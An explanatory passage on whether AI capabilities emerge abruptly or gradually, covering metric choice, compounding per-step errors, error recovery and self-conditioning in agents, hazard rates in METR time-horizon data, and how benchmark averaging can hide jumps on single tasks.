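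The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing performance.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) draws a testable prediction from the metric explanation. An ability that appears suddenly under an exact-match score should appear gradually under a continuous one, such as the log-probability of the right answer. A discontinuity in the continuous score would be evidence of a real one in the model. The Pythia results come close to showing this, but a probability can rise sharply while its logarithm rises steadily, and a gradual change can always be missed in the gap between saved versions of a model. Baherwani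 and colleagues have better evidence from an artificial task in which models had to combine a few scattered bits of a sequence. The loss, which is logarithmic, stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply.

These results also weaken the premise that a model's loss falls smoothly. The average loss does, but many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve, as Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and split the changes in its loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved. This revealed a group of examples that depended on carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not separated from the rest.

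A continuous metric is only one of several useful checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers also separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. The studies of jumps during training do not show that users will experience one, because laboratories do not release a new version every thousand training steps.

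### When only complete success counts

Even if every component improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued this in 2023 in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory). He compares a model to an athlete training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but the second is the useful one for someone who has to clear the hurdle.

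Barak concludes that emergence is not entirely a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, need several things to go right in succession. He adds that people often cannot divide a task into predictable parts before they have solved it. They may then be able to forecast a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve. Combined systems are easier to study because the orchestrator divides the task into parts and the developer can log every call. But the orchestrator may divide a new task badly, and the developer cannot tell from old logs whether it will.

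Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether people's own judgements have thresholds. The answer surely varies by task. A proof with a gap does not establish its theorem, although other mathematicians may be able to use parts of it. A payment to the wrong account is worse than no payment. A half-finished report, by contrast, can contain several good chapters, and most software is still useful when it lacks a feature or has minor bugs. (Software has all-or-nothing parts too, since one missing bracket can stop a program from running.)

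The value of a flawed result also depends on whether someone can find and fix its flaws. Suppose a person takes ten hours to write the report on European winters, and an AI system can draft it in 100 steps. A reviewer needs one hour to read the draft and half an hour to correct each error.

| Accuracy per step | Average errors | Hours saved with a reviewer | Drafts with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
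| 80% | 20 | −1 | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 6.5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 8.5 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 8.95 | 90% |

With a reviewer, the system becomes worth using at 82% accuracy per step, and its value rises linearly from there. It provides most of its benefit by 95%, when error-free drafts are still very rare. A client who has no reviewer and needs an error-free report gets almost nothing from the system at 95%, but gets a usable report nine times in ten at 99.9%.

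Edit distance is a sensible measure of value when a person corrects the output, and exact match is better when nobody does. A company that saves a little more time each year by having staff review an AI system's drafts might decide at some point to stop reviewing them. It could then replace most of the remaining human work within a few months, even though the system had improved gradually for years.

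### StepBench

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide data for comparing these ways of scoring in *STEPBENCH*. They collected 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow, on subjects from baking to computers. In one task, a model has to put the shuffled steps of a procedure back in their original order. They report both the share of procedures in exactly the right order and an edit-distance score, on which 100 means a perfect match.

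OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put 86.8% of two-step procedures in the right order, and its edit-distance score was also 86.8. The two scores must match for these procedures, because two steps are either in order or reversed. For procedures with nine or more steps, the share it ordered exactly right fell to 33.1%, while the edit-distance score fell only to 76.6. The long procedures it got wrong therefore had an average edit-distance score of about 65, so even in these the model usually kept much of the correct order.

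Schaeffer and colleagues would expect the gap between the scores, although the simple formula exaggerates it. If the model placed each of nine steps correctly 76.6% of the time, independently, it would get the whole order right only 9% of the time. The actual 33.1% suggests that mistakes cluster in some procedures and leave others error-free. The comparison also covers only short and long tasks for a single model, so it shows how task length affects a metric but doesn't show how a system improves over time.

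Neither score measures whether the instructions would work. The exact score penalizes swapping steps that can come in either order. The edit-distance score can give credit to a useless order, such as one that puts a cake in the oven before the batter is mixed. Rahmani and colleagues therefore also had models write complete plans from a stated goal, and used another model to judge whether each plan contained an error serious enough to prevent success. This judge agreed with the majority of three people on 82.5% of 200 sampled plans.

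Some plans failed because of one choice. A plan for blurring the background in a Zoom call led to the right menu but then had the user select a replacement image. Others differed from the original harmlessly. A plan for finding out how long a Linux computer had been running left out an option that only changes how the answer looks, and the judge accepted it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's plans passed this test 92.1% of the time, though it restored the exact order of only 63.0% of procedures overall. The two figures come from different tasks, but they show how misleading it would be to treat exact order as a measure of usefulness. The results for other models are a warning about the smoother scores:

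| Model | Exact order | Edit-distance score | Valid next steps | Valid complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.0% | 65.2 | 64.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.8% | 66.5 | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.3% | 70.3 | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.6% | 72.4 | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.0% | 80.6 | 79.7% | 92.1% |

Between the two smallest models, the share of valid complete plans rises from 11.2% to 55.0%, while the scores for single skills rise by only one to three points. Size alone does not explain this difference, since a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model reached 57.3% with slightly lower ordering scores than the original. A developer who tracked only the single-skill scores would have missed the improvement in complete plans.

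The metric critique therefore supports the conclusion that a steep all-or-nothing curve is not evidence of sudden improvement in a component. Counting errors per step will often reveal steady progress that the end-to-end score hides. The consequences of that progress will probably be gradual where people can repair flawed work, but where one error ruins the result and nobody checks it, as with an automatic payment, the steep curve accurately describes what users get.

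## Whether the steps of a real agent succeed and fail independently

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors do not make later errors more likely, and that the agent never repairs an error. Real agents break all three assumptions to some degree, which affects how steep their all-or-nothing curve is.

The chance of an error-free run is always the chance that step 1 succeeds, times the chance that step 2 succeeds after a correct step 1, and so on to the end. Replacing all these chances with a single *p*, which developers usually measure on short tasks, is doubtful. *p*ⁿ overestimates the agent's chance of success if steps fail more often inside a long run, and underestimates it if the agent repairs its errors.

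When an agent can recover from errors, its success rate on a whole task is less sensitive to its error rate on each step. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of the steps in a 100-step task. Without recovery, it succeeds 13% of the time, and halving the error rate raises this to 37%. If it repairs four out of five errors before they do damage, it succeeds 67% of the time, and halving the error rate raises this to 82%, a gain of about 15 percentage points instead of 23.

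Errors that lead to more errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps when its record so far is clean, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds 0.9 points to its error rate. The rate then climbs until it settles at 10%, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Lowering the clean rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the settled rate from 10% to 5%. If each point in the record added a full point or more, the rate would climb until nearly every step was wrong, so this threshold would be a critical point like the one in repeated voting.

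### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task so that models needed neither a plan nor outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total, without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time. That corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

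To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong. When all the past answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that a long context lowers accuracy by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such decline. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the largest models too. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

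However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. A run counted as a success only until its first error, and before that error the record contained no mistakes that could influence the model. Something else, such as the growing context, must have caused the early failures. Self-conditioning matters after the first error, in tasks where an agent can still recover or a few errors are acceptable.

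Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on a household task resembled it. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear whether a step in such a task was correct.

Several later studies found that models tend to repeat mistakes they can see. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard multiple-choice questions after a wrong answer had appeared in the conversation, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a failed attempt can bias a model towards the same error even when the prompt marks the attempt as wrong. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models did better by starting over than by repairing a failed program. Seeing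 their own failed program lowered the models' scores by 6.1 percentage points, while seeing correct solutions to other problems did not lower them. The disadvantage was clear at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but gone at 7 billion, so larger models may be less prone to this kind of self-conditioning.

Deleting errors from an agent's record can help when the errors exist only there. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably in a task of this kind. But an agent's errors can also change files, bookings or databases, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deleting errors from the history does harm when such changes remain. If the orchestrator in the Oslo example has saved the wrong station's temperatures, deleting the record of that step leaves the wrong file in place and removes the clue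 that something is wrong.

### What written reasoning changes

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. When the models had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four numbers, and none of the large models tested got beyond six. DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing before it answers, managed more than 100.

If steps succeeded or failed independently, going from 4 steps to 100 at the same overall success rate would require cutting the per-step error rate 25-fold, or halving it about 4.6 times. That would take the hypothetical laboratory more than four years. DeepSeek went from 4 steps to 100 by changing how the model worked.

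Reasoning in writing is closer to adding a component than to improving one. A model that answers directly has to do all the look-ups and additions inside the network before it writes the first digit, while a model that reasons in writing can do one addition, write down the result and read it back. Prompting models to write out their steps, without any new training, also lengthened the chains they could complete. In a harder version of the task, models that answered directly could not multiply even two small matrices.

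When Sinha and colleagues let a Gemma model vote among many direct answers, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would, its accuracy improved only slightly. Among models that did reason in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Grok 4 managed 384 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. The introduction of written reasoning therefore looks like a jump, followed by gradual improvement.

Reasoning also removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to seek a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that earlier turns may influence them less because the system deletes the reasoning from those turns. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context,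 and the Qwen3 models that used reasoning sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### How often agents recover

*ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery in ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged each step and found errors in 79% of the runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later recovered from 19% of the faulty steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

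Repairing 19% of errors has about the same effect on end-to-end success as lowering the error rate by 19%, which is about a third of the way to halving it. Ignoring recovery would therefore make *p*ⁿ only modestly inaccurate for this model. Qwen3-8B is small, though, and stronger models may recover much more often.

Timing is one reason recovery is difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then, the agent may have done a lot of work that depends on the error.

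Developers can also build recovery into the software around the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly saves the agent's context and the state of its environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and kinds of task, though the models themselves were no better at any single step.

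If an agent always repairs the same share of its errors, the rise from 10% to 90% success starts earlier but still takes about 4.5 halvings of the error rate. The rise is faster if recovery also improves. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors as the last and leaves half as large a share of them unrepaired. Unrepaired errors then fall fourfold per generation, and the rise takes just over two generations. Improving recovery can therefore make progress more abrupt, even though recovery makes the system less sensitive to errors at any given time.

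### Whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on

Another way to test the assumptions is to look at how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord argued in 2025 that a constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, and took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

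In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis of the same data had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ).

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1, and rises if *k* is greater than 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had longer time scales but similar shapes.

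The shape makes a great difference far from the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

| Shape | Success on a 10-hour task | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.1% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 20% | 0.04 seconds |

The last figure is absurd, so such a curve can't be trusted much at very high success rates. Ord makes a similar point about AI agents. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as high.

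The shape also affects how quickly an agent masters a given task. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, success rises from 10% to 90% in 16 months if the hazard is constant. This takes 27 months if the hazard decreases during the task (a shape of 0.6) and 8 months if it increases (a shape of 2).

However, Zhao proved that the success-against-length curve cannot show which of these is right. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 1% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 10% per minute. The average hazard starts at 5.5% and falls to 1.6% by the thirtieth minute, even though the hazard within each task is constant. It falls because the agent has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks by then, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025.

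Zhao's proof covers both METR's curve and the Weibull. METR's curve has the form 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. If β is below 1, some mixture of easy and hard tasks produces exactly this curve from constant hazards, and other mixtures produce it from falling or rising hazards. More data would not distinguish these cases, because the curves are identical. A slope above 1, however, rules out a constant hazard. For the Weibull curve, an estimate of 0.6 shows only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6.

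Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the example, the agent succeeds on 40% of 30-minute tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both succeed 28% of the time, because a first success suggests that the task is easy.

The agent also succeeds on 28% of 60-minute tasks, because with a constant hazard, two half-hour runs carry the same total risk as one hour-long run. The two short runs would be riskier than the long one if the hazard fell during a task, and safer if it rose. Comparing the two success rates therefore shows whether the hazard falls or rises. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards, but some evidence of rising hazards in the strongest models.

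### The same steps in a longer task

The comparison assumes that the first half-hour of a one-hour task is no harder than a half-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Results recorded only at the end of tasks usually cannot show whether this is true, so Zhao tested it in four experiments.

Each problem gave a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At every step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

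The difference was 15.5 percentage points in this experiment and between 9.5 and 14 in further comparisons on new problems. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 48 and 96 steps, it was 31.5 points. In one experiment, among runs that had been correct before step 19, Qwen3-8B failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when more steps followed.

The longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b they caused about half, and the request for more steps probably caused much of the rest. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. An orchestrator that splits up a long job could reduce its errors in the same way if it passes on correct intermediate results.

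The second half of the long task was also much harder than the first. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than if the second half of each problem had been as easy as the first. These were arithmetic problems given to two fairly small models, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents that write software or search the web.

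Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar effect with tasks unrelated to one another. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points. If errors were independent, a fall from 99% to 92% would cut the chance of answering all ten correctly from 90% to 43%.

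The models reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more of them. In a typical case, the amount of reasoning per question fell roughly as *m*^(−0.54), where *m* is the number of questions, so with ten questions each got about 29% as much reasoning as it would alone. The models could still answer questions that needed little reasoning, but they often failed those that needed a lot. A given model tended to fail the same questions in prompts of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.81, so the errors were not random. A developer who knows which tasks are likely to fail in a group can send them separately. Li and colleagues grouped questions this way and got about the same accuracy as answering each one alone, with less computation.

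### Losing track of the situation

An agent that rearranges objects or runs a series of tools has to remember what has changed. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments where the researchers could compare the agent's notes with the true situation after every step. They varied the number of facts the agent had to track and the number of conditions that linked its actions.

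In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with a state size of 20 or more. If each fact carried the same independent risk of error, a 99% success rate at size 5 would fall only to 96% at size 20. The actual drop was much larger, so the agent must have become less reliable at tracking each fact as the number of facts grew.

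The agent's notes usually went wrong before its actions did. Across three environments and two models, the agent lost track of the situation before attempting an impossible action in 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the boundary, typically two steps earlier. In the puzzle, Haiku's notes were 84% accurate three steps before the impossible action and 39% accurate at the time of the action. The agent had a component that checked its actions but could not stop or correct them. A component that could do so might have moved the boundary.

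With finer steps in state size, Song and Cai estimated where success collapsed for four models:

| Model | Critical state size |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

They conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later. The table only weakly supports this, because GPT-4o mini did better than the larger GPT-4o. They chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because pilot runs had shown a large drop in success. They claim only a sharp fall between neighbouring settings, not a phase transition in the strict physical sense.

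Even so, the finding suggests another way for gradual progress to produce a steep rise. If developers slowly increase the number of facts an agent can track from 10 to 20, the agent could go from almost always failing a job that involves 14 facts to almost always completing it once the limit reaches about 14. The same jump would come later for jobs with more facts. The agent's accuracy on small jobs would not help developers predict these jumps, because it was already perfect.

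### Combining steps as a separate skill

Steps that are easy for a model one at a time can also be difficult in combination. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 119 text-processing commands, such as sorting lines or keeping the first five. They then asked it for pipelines, in which each command works on the output of the previous one.

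To improve the model, Shin and colleagues had it write each command separately, joined the commands automatically and trained the model on the results. After three rounds, it wrote 88% of pipelines of two to six commands correctly if all the commands had appeared in training pipelines. If none had, it wrote 46% correctly, although it was still trained on those commands individually. When they instead trained the model on its own attempts at whole pipelines, it improved little.

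A model can therefore get better at a combined task by learning to combine steps it already knows, and its success rate on single commands does not measure this skill. The method also shows that an orchestrator can do the combining. If it requests each command separately and joins them itself, instead of having the model write the whole pipeline, the model only has to write each command correctly.

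Training can get stuck until a model has some of this skill. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to teach a small model to apply five text operations in a row, after it had learned to apply one or two. The model never produced a correct chain of five, so it received no reward and learned nothing, even with twice the computation. After a short period of training on combined examples, only 77% of which were correct, the same method produced steady improvement. On a programming task where the model sometimes succeeded from the start, this preparation only saved computation. Reinforcement learning reached 55.6% with the preparation and half the computation, compared with 54.3% without the preparation and with the full amount.

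### How far *p*ⁿ can be trusted

The formula is most reliable when every step starts from a short, clean context and the system checks each result before passing it on. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run came close to meeting these conditions. Zhao's restarted tasks suggest that a similar setup can keep accuracy from falling in other long calculations.

Using *p* from short tests, *p*ⁿ will usually overestimate the success rate of an agent that works through a long task in one growing context, unless the agent recovers well from mistakes. A better way to estimate *p* is to count how often each step in full-length runs succeeds when every earlier step was right. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of steps right in short tests but 98.5% inside a 100-step task. The short tests predict a 61% success rate, but the actual rate is 22%. A developer who found a way to keep the context clean could raise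 success by 39 points without improving the model's short-test score.

The rule that success rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 halvings of the error rate still holds if the error rates at all steps of the long task fall in the same proportion. But if the agent also gets better at recovering from errors, tracking the situation or combining steps, its success can rise faster than its error rates on single steps would suggest. If the agent reasons less about each step in a long task, its success can fall short of what those error rates suggest. Measurements of single steps can therefore show that a steep rise is possible, but its timing depends on how well the agent performs those steps within the full task.

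## Whether jumps on single tasks survive averaging over many tasks

An AI system can go from usually failing a single long task to usually succeeding within a few halvings of the error rate. Most published measures of AI progress are averages over dozens or thousands of tasks, and they tend to rise smoothly because success rates on different tasks rise steeply at different times. The average jumps only if success rates on many tasks rise together, which is most likely when one weak component has been limiting performance on all of them.

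### Steep curves with a gentle average

Suppose an agent attempts a benchmark with many tasks. On each task, its success rate rises from 10% to 90% while its time horizon doubles about 4.5 times, as it would with a constant hazard. A task's threshold is the point where success reaches 50%. The table compares thresholds spread evenly across ten doublings with thresholds that are all at the fifth doubling.

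| Doublings of the horizon | Average success, thresholds spread out | Average success, thresholds together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 28% | 6% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | 47% | 50% |
| 6 | 57% | 71% |
| 8 | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 92% | 98% |

With the thresholds spread out, the average takes 8.9 doublings to go from 10% to 90% and never gains more than 10 percentage points in one doubling. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, that is about 32 months, compared with 16 for a single task. Making the individual curves steeper hardly changes this, since the average would still take eight doublings even if every task switched from 0% to 100% at its threshold.

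When all the tasks have the same threshold, the average follows the same curve as a single task. It gains 65 points between the third and sixth doublings, compared with 29 points when the thresholds are spread out.

### Shared bottlenecks

Thresholds coincide when many tasks depend on the same missing ability. Suppose some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to save intermediate results in a file system and find them again, and the orchestrator usually mixes up the files. Let *b* be the chance that it handles the files correctly throughout a task, *q* the average success rate on these tasks when it does, and *w* the share of tasks that involve files. If *b* is the same for all of them, then

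gain in the average = *w* × *q* × (gain in *b*).

Suppose *q* = 60% and a new orchestrator raises *b* from 5% to 95%. Average success over all tasks rises by 54 points if every task involves files, by 27 if half do, and by about 5 if a tenth do. A 5-point rise looks like ordinary progress, even though average success on the tasks that involve files has gone from 3% to 57%.

One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* calls such a bottleneck a reverse salient, a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. He noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. The article argues that people can conclude AI will never do something when only one weakness prevents it, and that the whole system can leap forward once a laboratory fixes that weakness. It adds that the fix may come quickly because laboratories focus on bottlenecks, as they did with mathematics.

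However, the average will jump only if the shared ability is the last one missing for most of the tasks. If the coding model also fails at most of them, *q* is small and better file handling helps little. When the coding model later improves, the tasks may cross their thresholds one at a time.

For a jump to survive averaging, the tasks also have to rely on the shared component to a similar degree. The error rate has to halve about 6.6 more times for a task with 500 file operations to reach its threshold than for a task with five, so the average score on a benchmark with a range of such tasks rises gradually. Tasks reach their thresholds closest together when they depend on an ability that a system either has or lacks, such as file system access or knowledge of a tool call's format. Combined systems probably have more of these shared bottlenecks than single models, since every task goes through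 the same orchestrator.

METR's data contain a possible example. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve. Four of these came from RE-Bench, a set of optimisation tasks in AI research. Between the two models, the success rates on these four tasks rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100%.

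Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, so a shared ability may explain these leaps. Barry takes the leaps mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the result. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes the horizon of most other models by no more than 10%.

Thresholds also cluster among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found about equally difficult for AI systems. An agent's time horizon can pass quickly through this range without a jump in its success rates, because tasks of the same length still vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 15-minute horizon differed much less from one with a 4-minute horizon, at every task length, than other horizon gains would suggest, so a jump in the horizon within this range overstates the change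 in what the agent can do.

### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

Averaging can only hide jumps that exist, so it matters how steep the curves for single tasks are. METR runs each AI several times on the same task, which gives some evidence of this steepness. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard, all of an AI's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

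The expected figure is already high because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given AI that the result is nearly certain. The contrast is greater for tasks near the time horizon. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run of a roughly two-hour task, six runs (METR's standard number) would all have the same result on only 3% of such tasks. METR reports that this happened on two thirds of them.

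Zhao cites another analysis of these data, by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If AI systems always or never solved each task, the two lengths would be the same. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about seven times shorter, given the average slope of METR's curves. So results on individual tasks are much more predictable than the average success rate suggests, but AI systems still solve some tasks on only some attempts.

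Getting the same result on every run of a task doesn't show how quickly models go from failing it to solving it as they improve. An AI with a 10% chance of success will fail six times in a row more than half the time, so its success rate may already be rising on a task that looks impossible. Zhao's estimates of the steepness of single-task curves are more informative. For the strongest models in METR's newer data, the median estimate implies that success on one task rises from 10% to 90% over about 2.3 doublings, not 4.5. This assumes that a better model has the same effect as a shorter task. The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the data no longer ruled out 4.5 doublings for any of these models.

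### How much tasks of the same length differ

METR fits each AI's success rate with the curve 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon and β is the slope. This curve is an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. For the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, (*t*/*h*)^β has to fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, which takes log₂(81) / β doublings of the horizon. With a slope of 0.8, that is 7.9 doublings, compared with 4.5 for one task under a constant hazard. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies 7.3 doublings.

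If each task has a constant hazard, the extra width must come from differences between tasks. A slope of 0.8 would require a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length to be as hard as a typical task 6.5 times as long.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated these differences with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses only the record of which pupils answered which questions correctly to estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. Moss treated AI systems as the pupils and METR's tasks as the questions, and modelled each task's difficulty as depending on its human time plus a random amount. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its human time was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

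An 80% time horizon can mean the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time either on a task of typical difficulty or on a task picked at random. The two definitions give the same horizon at a 50% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, while METR had reported 15 minutes. Across models, Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for a task picked at random.

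They differ at 80% because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of typical 20-minute tasks. A third of 20-minute tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical 4-minute tasks, and a third are as hard as typical 100-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, the AI succeeds on 96% of the easy ones but only 33% of the hard ones, so its overall rate is 70%. Its overall rate on such a mixture reaches 80% when the tasks are about 11 minutes long. Moss's model allows for much harder exceptions, which shorten the horizon further.

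Moss treated the human times as exact, but researchers had estimated them for tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Barry calculates that one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four, and Moss's model counts such errors as differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model, which handled the estimated times separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than far shorter. The tenfold figure is therefore doubtful. But timing errors flatten the averaged curve just as real differences in difficulty do, so its gentle slope is still poor evidence that single tasks improve slowly.

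### Rising tides and crashing waves

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew a reassuring conclusion from an average that changes gradually. They distinguished a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, from a rising tide, in which it improves gradually on tasks of all lengths. They had 41 language models write answers for more than 6,000 workplace tasks, and experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

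Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the acceptance rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' acceptance rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They concluded that progress is mostly gradual across many tasks, so individual workers are less likely to be caught unprepared.

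The conclusion about individual workers does not follow from the average. The average would rise from 60% to 70% if one task in eight went from 10% to 90% and the rest stayed the same. Among 6,648 tasks, that would be 831 abrupt changes in 15 months. The average would rise just as much if every task improved by ten points.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether pooling different models or occupations had flattened the curve, and mostly found gentle slopes for each model and job family too. But these curves also combine many tasks. Only five models attempted each example of a task, which is too few to trace how its success rate rises.

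Task length also predicts difficulty only weakly in their data. The slope is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, and METR considers a time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if the slope is below 0.25 for most models. If models suddenly mastered a group of similar tasks, the gains would be spread across many task lengths, so a chart of success against length would show a small rise everywhere.

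The study is better evidence about shared bottlenecks. Newer models improved by similar amounts at all task lengths and in most job families, so it is unlikely that one missing ability was holding back most of these tasks and then suddenly appeared. However, every task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information. This excluded work that involves editing files, using other software or going back and forth with people, which is where an orchestrator's weaknesses would matter most.

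### What the average means for one task

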